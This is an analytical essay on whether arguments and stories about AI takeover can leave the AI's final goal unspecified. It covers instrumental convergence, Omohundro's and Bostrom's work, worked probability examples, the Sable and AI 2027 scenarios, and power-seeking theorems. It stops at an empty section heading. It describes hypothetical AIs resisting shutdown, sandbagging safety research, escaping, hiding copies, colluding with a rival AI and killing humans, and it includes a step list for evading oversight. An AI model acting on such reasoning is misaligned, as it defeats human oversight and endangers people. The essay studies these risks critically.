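# Leaving the AI's final goal unspecified in arguments and stories about AI takeover

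## Final goals, instrumental goals and the argument in outline

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control over humanity against its will. Many arguments and stories about how this could happen don't specify what the AI ultimately wants. Writers leave this out because they think an AI will be better able to get whatever it wants if it keeps running, controls more resources and has nobody interfering with it. On this view, a capable AI would pursue those things whether it cared about paperclips, mathematics or something no human has a word for. If they are right, the AI's final goal makes little difference to whether a takeover happens, and leaving it unspecified doesn't weaken the argument or story.

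### Two kinds of goal

A woman sets her alarm for six to catch the train to her sister's wedding. Being at the wedding is her final goal, something she wants for its own sake. Getting up at six and catching the train are instrumental goals, which she has only because they help her achieve something else. If a friend offers her a lift, she will probably give up the train, but she will still want to be at the wedding.

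People with very different final goals can share an instrumental goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values filing for its own sake, but not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of most other things a person might want. A tax office can therefore predict, without knowing a stranger's final goals, that the stranger will probably file. The argument about AI rests on the same kind of prediction.

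Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so such a prediction can't be skipped by assuming that a very intelligent machine would have sensible aims. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, and an agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on Boracay as readily as to do anything else. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

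Bostrom uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the natural objection that a clever enough being would work out what is worth wanting. The character cares about his own pains and pleasures except those that fall on a future Tuesday, so he would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom similarly says that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

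The thesis concerns which agents are possible and implies nothing about which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom addresses likelihood only briefly, saying that simple goals such as calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

### Pursuing a goal, in numbers

To make "pursues a goal" precise, writers on the subject usually borrow from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximiser takes each option open to it, multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the option, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

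$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

where $a$ is an option, $o$ an outcome and $u$ the utility function.

An example with invented numbers shows how an instrumental goal follows from this sum. A robot's utility is the number of chess games it will play, and it will play 1,000 if it keeps running. There is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before the first game, so doing nothing is worth 900 expected games. Disabling the switch would take the time of 20 games, which leaves 980, so the robot disables it. Nobody gave the robot a wish to survive, and the same numbers would give the same result for paperclips or digits of pi. If disabling the switch took the time of 150 games, however, it would be worth only 850 games, and the robot would leave the switch alone.

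In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) adopts this model and calls it a substantive assumption. He points out that the assumption concerns how an agent pursues its goals. It doesn't restrict what those goals are, since an expected utility maximiser can rank final outcomes in any order.

The best-known argument that real AI systems will fit the model comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that systems able to improve themselves will come to represent their goals as utility functions. In a presentation of the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he appealed to a theorem of economics under which an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to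 Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors have a reason to find and exploit such flaws. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would have a reason to remove even the flaws that nobody has exploited yet, so long as removing them did not take too many resources.

Bostrom is less convinced by this. He notes that an agent that does not expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of correcting them. Tarsney uses the model throughout but also doubts that optimisation pressure must turn every capable agent into an expected utility maximiser. It seems safest to treat the model as an idealisation that makes the argument easy to state, and to leave open how closely any particular AI resembles it.

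### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent values

Omohundro's paper is also the source of the first well-known list of instrumental goals that AIs would share. He called them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, counts six, and the abstract that Omohundro posted on his website divides naturally into that number:

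- to model their own workings and improve themselves;
- to clarify their goals and act as rational economic agents;
- to protect their utility functions from modification;
- to protect from corruption whatever they use to measure utility;
- to protect themselves from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

(Other lists are in circulation. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also gives a set of four, among them creativity, which goes back to a paper Omohundro wrote in 2007.)

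Protecting utility measurement is the least obvious item. Suppose a chess robot counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. But if its goal is to win actual games, a false count hinders it, so it has a reason to keep the register accurate.

In the talk, Omohundro said that unless its designers took great care, even a chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He said he did not care what a system's goal was, or whether it was built from neural networks or theorem provers. Years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarized the argument for self-protection in a form he said his nine-year-old nephew easily understood: a machine whose goal is to play good chess cannot play when it is off, so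 it should try to stay on.

Omohundro thought the drives had exceptions. For instance, an agent might add a taste for revenge to its own utility function and show the new function to its rivals as a deterrent. The words "unless explicitly counteracted" also make the drives defaults that designers could in principle remove, and he concluded that designers must be very careful.

Waser, who works on how to build a safe artificial "self", objected as early as 2008 that humans are a counterexample. He argued that any intelligence with foresight will notice that trampling on others works only until they band together against it. Waser reports that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied by asking what happens if the AI is too powerful for humans to threaten. The reply has force, but it adds a condition. Whether an AI does better by taking what it needs or by cooperating depends on its strength relative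 to everyone else, as well as on what it wants.

Four years after Omohundro's paper, Bostrom gave the idea the name it now carries, instrumental convergence, and a more careful statement. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. He names five, and attaches conditions to each:

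- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there. But a program that can copy itself need not care about any one copy.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals as they are. An agent that will want something else tomorrow will not work tomorrow for what it wants today. Bostrom thinks this more basic than survival for software, though an agent might still change its goals to make a promise credible, or to save the cost of storing a part it will never use.
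- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning tends to mean better decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for it.
- Technological perfection. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values, provided that developing and learning to use it does not cost too much.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

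Bostrom argues that even an agent with a very limited goal could have reason to acquire more resources. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an expected utility maximiser with no better use for the resources would keep checking. The argument assumes that the agent can get the extra resources without giving up anything it cares about. Bostrom says that agents that can't expand easily, or that face rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile.

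Tarsney observes that power plays little explicit part in Omohundro's paper or in Bostrom's, and that later researchers made it central. The change makes sense. If power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, then survival, resources, information and better reasoning all add to it, so a single claim about power can replace separate claims about each.

### The premises, and who disputes them

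Put in terms of power, the argument runs in five steps. People dispute every one of them, for different reasons.

1. The AI has goals and pursues them capably. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, mentions the doubt that a machine able to play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic need want anything at all. Other critics grant that it has goals and object that the argument assumes goals of a special sort, such as open-ended ones, which more resources or more time can always serve better.

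2. Nobody can foresee what those goals will be. Against this, Gallow notes, one might think that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want. Tarsney uses a weaker premise in its place: before an AI is in use, it is hard to be very confident that training has removed an unwelcome default tendency. He adds that he does not know whether this will prove hard.

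3. Almost any goal makes power useful. Several researchers have offered theorems in support. The main quarrel is over "almost any", which means nothing until someone says how to weigh one set of possible goals against another. Exceptions certainly exist, and the LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

4. So the AI will seek power. Gallow's chief objection falls here, since a thing can be useful to have and still not be worth the cost of pursuing. Experiments in which researchers change or remove an AI's goal, and watch whether the behaviour persists, bear on this step as well.

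5. So humans lose control. This takes an AI that succeeds in its attempt as well as one that makes it. A further dispute concerns what becomes of people afterwards, and whether that depends on what the AI wants.

Bostrom's version is more guarded than this outline. His example is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. He writes that such an agent would have reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with humans as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and try to destroy them once it expected that to produce more. He also warns that convergence does not make an AI's particular actions easy to predict. An observer could expect it to seek resources without knowing how it would do so.

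### The weighted sum

The relation between an AI's goal and the chance of takeover fits in one line of elementary probability. Write $w(g)$ for the weight of a possible final goal $g$, that is, the probability that the AI ends up with it. The weights add up to 1. Then

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \sum_{g} w(g)\, P(\text{takeover} \mid g)$$

For each goal, one multiplies the probability that an AI with that goal would take over by the goal's weight, then adds up the results. Gallow does something similar, putting a probability distribution over everything an AI might want and working out which choices are likely. If an AI takes over only when it seeks power, the probability that an AI with goal $g$ takes over is the probability that it seeks power times the probability that it succeeds if it does. The strength of the AI and its rivals affects the second of these probabilities, and often the first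 as well, because an agent with no prospect of success has less reason to try.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. Sort all possible goals into three classes. An AI with a goal from class A takes over with probability 0.9, one from class B with probability 0.5, and one from class C never does. Suppose the weights of the classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then the probability of takeover is

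$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.69$$

Now exchange the weights of A and C and leave everything else alone:

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.24$$

Two people could agree on what an AI with each kind of goal would do and still differ this much, because they disagree about which goals an AI is likely to have. Counting goals would not settle the disagreement, since class A might contain a million goals for every one in class C and still carry little weight if the way developers train AI systems tends to produce goals from class C. The orthogonality thesis would not settle it either, since both sets of weights are consistent with an intelligent agent being able to have any of these goals.

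The weights affect the total unless the probability of takeover is the same in every class. If it were 0.9 in all three, the total would be 0.9 under any weighting, and an author who never named the AI's goal would have left out nothing that affected the answer. This is approximately true if the exceptions have very little combined weight, which is what "almost any goal" has to mean for the omission to be harmless.

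## Takeover stories with no named goal, and the case for writing them so

The writer of a takeover story has to decide how much readers need to know about what the AI wants. Bostrom's best-known example gives the AI an absurd goal that could stand in for almost any other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent opponents of building superhuman AI, wrote a story about a machine whose strange preferences they left vague. A group of forecasters instead specified their AI's drives at each stage of its training. The plots are more alike than this difference suggests.

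### Paperclips, and a plan with no stated purpose

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it starts out managing a factory, then turns first the Earth and then larger and larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom could have given it almost any other goal and told much the same story. Another AI in the book, whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, also takes the Earth apart to build computers for the calculation.

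Paperclips are a useful example partly because they're silly. No reader will suppose that the AI hates people or that the factory's owners wanted the disaster, so the cause has to lie in how the AI pursues its goal. But making as many paperclips as possible is an open-ended goal, and some critics say the whole argument assumes a goal of that kind, so paperclips aren't a neutral choice.

Bostrom's fullest account of how a takeover might go comes two chapters earlier, in chapter 6, and has four phases. Researchers build an AI that at first depends on them for its improvement. It becomes better at designing AI than they are and starts to improve itself. It then plans in secret and hides how capable it has become, and it acts openly once humans can no longer stop it. The AI plans how to achieve its long-term goals, but readers can follow the plot without knowing what they are. A 2014 commentary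 on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions places the argument that such an AI would do harm in chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", and treats Bostrom's claims about agency and goals as the groundwork for that argument. Chapter 6 is therefore mostly about whether an AI that tried to take over would succeed, while the AI's goal bears most directly on whether it would try.

### Sable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI named Sable. SuperSummary's study guide of the same name summarizes the plot chapter by chapter. A company named Galvanic runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, and sets it to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. By the end of the story, Sable has become a superintelligence, humanity is dead, and machines are taking apart the planets.

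Sable's preferences first come up during the overnight run. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, on the book's website, quotes the passage in which training has left Sable with tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem, and "to never waste a scarce resource". Sable doesn't seek knowledge only for the sake of the mathematics, and it doesn't enjoy knowledge as a person might. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these tendencies as the seeds of weird preferences that nobody intended, but they don't say what those preferences are. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, also on the site, mentions only "strange and alien preferences".

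Sable's wants affect the plot in at least four more places.

The AI decides to escape because it could accomplish more without its constraints. For that to be a reason, it has to want something it can't get enough of where it is.

Sable then holds back on its assigned work. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video retelling, quotes the passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract more attention than it wants. Holding back is consistent with a great many final goals, though not with the goal of proving the hypothesis as soon as possible.

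The third place comes after Sable has stolen a copy of itself and found computers to run it on. Sable wants to become more intelligent, but the usual method is gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, and that would change what it wants. It therefore waits until three years after it left the laboratory, when it finally understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself and keep its preferences. Bostrom's goal-content integrity determines the pace of the whole story here, and would do the same for an AI that loved prime numbers.

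Finally, Sable sabotages rival AI projects and releases a virus that gives people cancer. It still needs human workers to keep its computers running, so it chooses a disease that lets it decide whom to save. Once it no longer needs them, the remaining humans die, either because it kills them or as a side effect of its construction work. Whether their deaths have to follow is a separate dispute. The story ends before Sable reaches other galaxies, where what it does would reveal its final goal.

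According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares use a coda to the story to present only the ending as a prediction, with Sable's technology, Galvanic's precautions and the steps of the escape as illustrations. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* also reports that they offer the story as just an example. They chose the middle of the plot partly for the reader's convenience. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones, and that they could have gone almost directly from the overnight run to superintelligence. Leaving out the goal is consistent with this, because they predict only the ending and think it would be much the same for nearly any goal Sable might have had.

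### An AI with named drives

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it trains a series of AIs from Agent-1 to Agent-5. The writers, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland, say that they are very uncertain about the goals of such systems and that the literature has reached no consensus. They still describe one specific hypothesis to make the scenario concrete.

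In "AI 2027", OpenBrain first succeeds in training Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest, then trains it to complete long and difficult tasks. Information, resources and the good opinion of humans help with nearly all of these tasks, so the model learns to pursue them, at first as a way of being a better assistant. Working out each time why a step serves that purpose takes computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so the model does it less and less, until it pursues those things for their own sake. By September 2027 Agent-4 has "a complicated mess of different 'drives'", which "AI 2027" summarises as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. The collective of Agent-4 copies minds being shut down, although a single copy doesn't, since this happens all the time in OpenBrain's research.

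These drives explain much of Agent-4's behaviour. It does most of its assigned work, partly from an impulse to solve problems and partly because OpenBrain would retrain it if it stopped being useful. It secretly does poor work on the small fraction of safety research that might expose it, and on research that would lead to its replacement. When it designs Agent-5, it has to ask which of its many preferences are its real goals. AI Futures Project has it put off most of that question and give Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. That means gathering power and removing threats so that Agent-4 can later grow and flourish however it likes, with "details to be figured out along the way".

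So even the story that names its AI's goals leaves much of their content for later. Lifland discussed the choice in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety. The team began by admitting that they didn't know what the AIs would want, then listed hypotheses and put the one they thought most likely into the story. In the story, the AIs adopt as final goals the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom had listed. In most versions of the argument, an AI seeks influence because it is useful for something else. Agent-4 wants influence for its own sake, so the story doesn't need to argue that influence is useful. It does need to assume that training can make an AI value as ends what it first pursued as means.

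The plot also includes an example of convergence. DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, has goals somewhat different from Agent-5's, but recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself given the chance. The two make a deal against the humans. In Lifland's summary, by 2030 the AIs control nearly everything and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. Its AIs turn out to share their developers' aims, and humans stay in control. Lifland says the rest goes much as it does in the first ending. The outcome in this scenario therefore depends almost entirely on whether the AIs have the goals their developers intended, and very little on how Agent-5's unwelcome goals differ from DeepCent-2's.

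### Fuel, cables and chess

Yudkowsky and Soares justify leaving the goal out with a comparison to drivers in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel sometimes. Like Bostrom's tax return, the comparison illustrates how people can make some fairly easy predictions about what a superintelligence will do even if they can't guess its deepest motives.

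Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more elaborate comparison. A traveller lands on a distant planet and finds huge metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. She doesn't know what the structure is for, but she can conclude that somebody built it for some purpose, because many different purposes would lead a builder to use such cables. Moving energy efficiently is useful for making cars, building computers or supporting life, and the most efficient cable would probably be much the same in each case.

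Some invented numbers show how strong her inference is. Suppose that before noticing the cables she thought the structure a thousand times likelier to be natural than built. Natural processes produce superconducting cables in one such structure in a million, and builders, taking all their possible purposes together, use them in three out of ten. The odds that somebody built it are now

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{0.3}{0.000001} = 300 \text{ to } 1$$

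If builders used superconducting cables in only one structure out of a hundred, the odds would still be 10 to 1 in favour of a builder, and the traveller could be fairly confident. But if she then met a builder about to start work, it would be foolish to predict from the same figure that it would lay superconducting cables. She was reasoning from an effect back to an agent, which only requires the share of goals that lead to the behaviour to be much larger than nature's rate. The takeover argument predicts what an agent will do, so it needs that share to be large in its own right. The alien machine illustrates well how to reason about an unknown purpose, but it makes the takeover argument look a little easier than it is.

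Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. According to SuperSummary, they argue that a person playing against it can't predict its moves but can easily predict who will win. Arbital makes a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, on the condition that the observer knows what the player is trying to achieve. Stockfish meets that condition because everyone knows it is trying to checkmate its opponent, but nobody knows what Sable is trying to do. To predict that Sable will win, the claim about convergence therefore has to establish that whatever the AI wants, getting it involves beating us. Arbital suggests that sufficiently coarse choices can be predicted without knowing the goal. For example, if a very capable player of an enormously complicated game must choose at the start between gathering more resources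 later and never gathering any again, one can guess which it will pick without understanding the game.

### What an AI would do whatever it wanted

Yudkowsky and Soares go well beyond a single coarse choice. They put themselves in the position of a young superintelligence on Earth and list what they would do. In shortened form, the AI would:

- avoid any action that might lead people to shut it down, or even make them suspicious;
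- get a copy of itself running where those people can't see it;
- shrink its code and hide copies widely, some in places nobody knows about, such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert;
- develop its own supply chains and factories, perhaps by hiring people for small, separate tasks that reveal nothing;
- defend these, and take away humans' ability to damage them, for example with nuclear weapons;
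- prevent its developer and everyone else from creating an AI that could compete with it;
- make itself smarter, and design better versions that keep its preferences;
- develop technology that works without human help, and then acquire a great deal more of everything.

They give a reason for each step that doesn't mention the AI's final goal. The AI would avoid shutdown for the reason Omohundro gave. It would prevent competitors because a second superintelligence might take a share of the universe's resources or destroy the first. They add that the AI would prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century, and that it would prefer plans in which others make as few decisions as possible. They expect an AI's strategy to be at least as useful as this one, though they don't claim it would take exactly these steps.

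The story of Sable follows the list closely, as expected, since the same two people wrote both. *AI 2027* is a better check, and it departs from the list at the second step. According to AI Futures Project, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its datacentre, because an attempt would put its growing role at risk. As long as it appears loyal, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor. Agent-4 wants influence and security as much as Sable does, but staying put is the better way for it to get them.

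### Beating the alternatives

Arbital has a test that deals with cases like this. You can get to San Francisco by buying a plane ticket for $20,000. That certainly beats staying at home, if San Francisco is where you want to be. But someone else sells a ticket for $400, so a traveller with other uses for her money won't buy the expensive one. To call a strategy convergent, it isn't enough that it would help with most goals. It has to be better for most goals than everything else the agent could do. Let $X$ be the set of plans that follow the strategy. An agent with utility function $U$ will follow it if

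$$\max_{\pi \in X} E[U \mid \pi] \;>\; \max_{\pi \notin X} E[U \mid \pi]$$

where $\pi$ is a plan and $E[U \mid \pi]$ is the expected utility of carrying it out. On the left is the best plan that uses the strategy, and on the right the best plan that doesn't.

The best plan is more likely to involve a broad strategy than a narrow one. "Acquire resources" covers so many plans that the best of them will probably beat any plan that doesn't acquire resources. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" covers few plans, and some other method is probably better. "Escape from the datacentre" seems closer to this narrow kind of strategy. That is a reason to trust the general claim about power more than any particular item on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. They could accept this, since they say only that the AI will do at least as well.

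A specific strategy can still set a minimum for what an AI should be expected to achieve. Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that nobody is yet opposing could make $10^{55}$ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and using all the matter it reaches. Then one should expect it to make at least that many, even if it chooses a different strategy. Anyone who thinks it will do something gentler has to explain how the gentler plan produces more. Arbital applies this to the suggestion that an AI would trade with humans and respect their property. Trading would produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but if nobody can see a way to reach $10^{55}$ by trading, then respecting property isn't a convergent strategy.

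Arbital applies the same check to three other goals: making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and filling the galaxies with happy beings. In each case, for any plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more joule of energy. Even an agent protecting the button could use up a star to build another fortress around it, raising the chance that it stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999. So an unopposed agent with any of these goals would use every joule it could get.

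The word "unopposed" matters a great deal here. Suppose that humans are in the way, that a takeover attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that an AI whose attempt fails gets nothing. The paperclip maximiser could instead trade peacefully and make, say, $10^{20}$ paperclips. It will prefer the attempt if $p \times 10^{55} > 10^{20}$, which means its chance of success must be better than one in $10^{35}$. The guardian of the button gets 0.999 if it keeps the peace and 0.9999 if it takes over successfully. It will prefer the attempt only if $0.9999\,p > 0.999$, so its chance of success has to exceed about 99.91%. Both agents would take more resources if no one opposed them, but opposition would deter the guardian unless it was almost certain to win. Arbital's test therefore supports convergence on acquiring unclaimed resources much better than it supports convergence on taking them from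 someone who can fight back. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that a superintelligence can wait until its chance of success is as high as it needs, as Agent-5 does when it decides against a coup in 2027 because humans might still be able to switch it off.

### Does leaving out the goal make a story likelier?

A claim never becomes more probable when someone adds a detail to it. "An AI takes over" covers every way in which that could happen, so it's at least as probable as "an AI takes over in order to make paperclips". In the notation of the weighted sum,

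$$P(\text{takeover and goal } g) = w(g)\,P(\text{takeover} \mid g) \;\le\; P(\text{takeover})$$

Lifland acknowledged the trade-off in the AXRP interview. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is worthwhile even if any particular version is unlikely. He recalled, though he wasn't sure of the figure, that the team had given the goals in their story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If so, a takeover by an AI with exactly those goals can be at most 20% likely, even if such an AI would certainly take over, but this limit doesn't apply to a story that leaves the goal unspecified.

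This is a sound reason for leaving the goal out, but it proves less than it seems to. Take a named goal with a weight of 0.15, and suppose an AI that had it would take over with probability 0.9. The story that names this goal has a probability of $0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.135$. What happens when the writer deletes the name depends on all the other goals. If an AI with any of them would also take over with probability 0.9, the total rises to 0.9. If an AI with any of the others would do so with probability 0.05, the total is

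$$0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.05 = 0.1775$$

In both cases the story without a named goal is more likely than the story with one, as the rule requires. But a takeover is very likely in the first case and probably won't happen in the second. Readers can't use the rule to work out which case is real. For that they need evidence about what AIs with the other goals would do, and about how much weight those goals deserve. A writer who leaves the goal unnamed has to defend a claim about nearly every goal an AI could have, instead of a claim about a single goal such as making paperclips. If the case for convergence is good, one general argument can support that broader claim. If it isn't, the claim still needs a defense, and leaving out the goal has only made that harder to notice.

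The rule helps people who expect things to go well just as much, because they can leave out the goal too. "An AI with some goal or other never takes over" is likelier than "an AI that wants to cure diseases never takes over".

The goal is only one detail among many. A story with a 16-hour run, a stolen copy and a disease that causes twelve kinds of cancer is already extremely improbable, and leaving Sable's goal unspecified barely changes that. Yudkowsky and Soares disclaim the details and assign a high probability only to the ending.

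Picking the most likely option for every detail doesn't produce a likely story either. Lifland's example was an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include one. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in five years is $1 - 0.97^{60}$, or about 84%. Likewise, if the most likely goal has a probability of 15%, a writer who picks it will probably be wrong, and its inclusion in the story doesn't show that anyone believed the AI would have that goal.

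Forecasters still have good reasons to name a goal. AI Futures Project complains that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and argues that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. A writer who leaves the goal unnamed can't be shown to be wrong about it. Naming a goal also makes writers answer questions they could otherwise skip. To give Agent-4 its drives, the team had to explain how training would produce them, why OpenBrain would fail to train them away, and why the collective cares about survival when its members don't. Their answers may be wrong, and they warn that their account of what goes on inside a network is speculative, since nobody can yet inspect one and list its drives. But readers can see the answers and argue with them. Lifland also expects a scenario to feel more real to readers than an abstract argument. So details can make a story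 more convincing while making it less probable, and this risk applies to the Sable story as much as to his own team's scenario.

### Possible agents and actual laboratories

Arbital attaches several caveats to claims of convergence, and some of them bear directly on the stories.

Takeover stories with no named goal describe most cases, but not all. An agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors won't lay superconducting cables, and an agent whose limited task comes with a penalty for side effects might use as few resources as it can. Knowing what most possible goals would lead an agent to do is informative only while its actual goal is unknown. If you love a certain oak tree, it doesn't matter that most of the preferences you might have had would lead you to cut it down for wood.

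Agents also don't need a separate urge to do what is convergent, any more than airline passengers need a drive to buy tickets. A paperclip maximiser won't tear down a working paperclip factory just to own the scrap metal. On this account, Sable seeks power only where power helps it get something else it wants. *AI 2027* is in effect a story about a special case that Arbital allows for, because its Agent-4 wants influence for its own sake. Natural selection gave humans a curiosity that is now independent of any use for what they learn, and some ways of developing AI might do something similar.

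A claim of convergence is about how many of all possible agents would follow a given strategy by default. (Arbital suggests a rough threshold of 90% of the goals that short computer programs could express.) The most important caveat is that it implies nothing about how likely developers are to want an AI without the default tendency, try to build one, and succeed. Arbital's entry says explicitly that they might, for instance by building systems with limited tasks. Convergence implies only that they would have to do it deliberately, and that if they failed they would be left with the default.

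The stories, by contrast, are about laboratories. Galvanic and OpenBrain train particular systems by particular methods, so Arbital's claim supports either plot only with a further premise about what those methods produce. Yudkowsky and Soares state theirs on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, where they say that superintelligences built with current methods could end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can't easily predict or shape. If that's right, the space of possible goals is at least a rough guide to the goals a laboratory's system will have, but it may be a poor guide if training reliably narrows the range. The paperclip maximiser includes hardly any premise about training methods, which is why it works as an illustration but is weak as a forecast.

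Lifland told AXRP that if he had to estimate the chances, he would probably start with one training process that might plausibly produce a very capable AI, rather than with the space of all goals. He would ask which goals could feasibly come out of that process, and how strongly developers can select among them by changing the training, testing the result and training again. He said he hasn't done this, partly because it seems very hard.

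## Theorems that say most goals favour power

Lifland would start from a training process and ask which goals it could produce. Researchers who have tried to prove that power is useful for almost any goal have mostly started with every goal an agent could have, then counted how many favour power. The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2021. They prove that in a certain kind of simplified environment, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which usually means staying switched on.

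### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The agent in this model is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it picks an action, which moves it to another state or keeps it where it is. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends in the state. Rewards play the same role as utilities in the chess robot's sum, except that they add up over time.

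An agent may care less about later rewards than about earlier ones. To allow for this, the model multiplies a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step from now and 8.1 if it comes two steps from now. A path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ has the value

$$V = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

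A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible value. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent behaviour.

Their running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can never come back. If it shuts down, it stays in that state forever. Each room has an entrance that leads to a lower corner and an upper corner. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner indefinitely or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent can't stay in the upper corner and has to go straight back to the lower one. Turner and colleagues keep this layout fixed and ask what an optimal agent does as the rewards vary. The varying rewards represent uncertainty about what the agent wants.

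### Power as average success

They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of starting in $s$ and following the best policy for the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

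Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has power 1/2, because the agent will collect one reward forever and the average reward is 1/2. The lower corner of the right-hand room has power 2/3, because the agent can settle in whichever corner has the higher reward, and the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. The lower corner of the left-hand room has power of about 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$, because if the upper corner has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step.

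These figures depend on the distribution. If it were certain that only the shutdown state had a reward, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues point this out, and it is why they need a precise definition of "most".

### Copies and permutations

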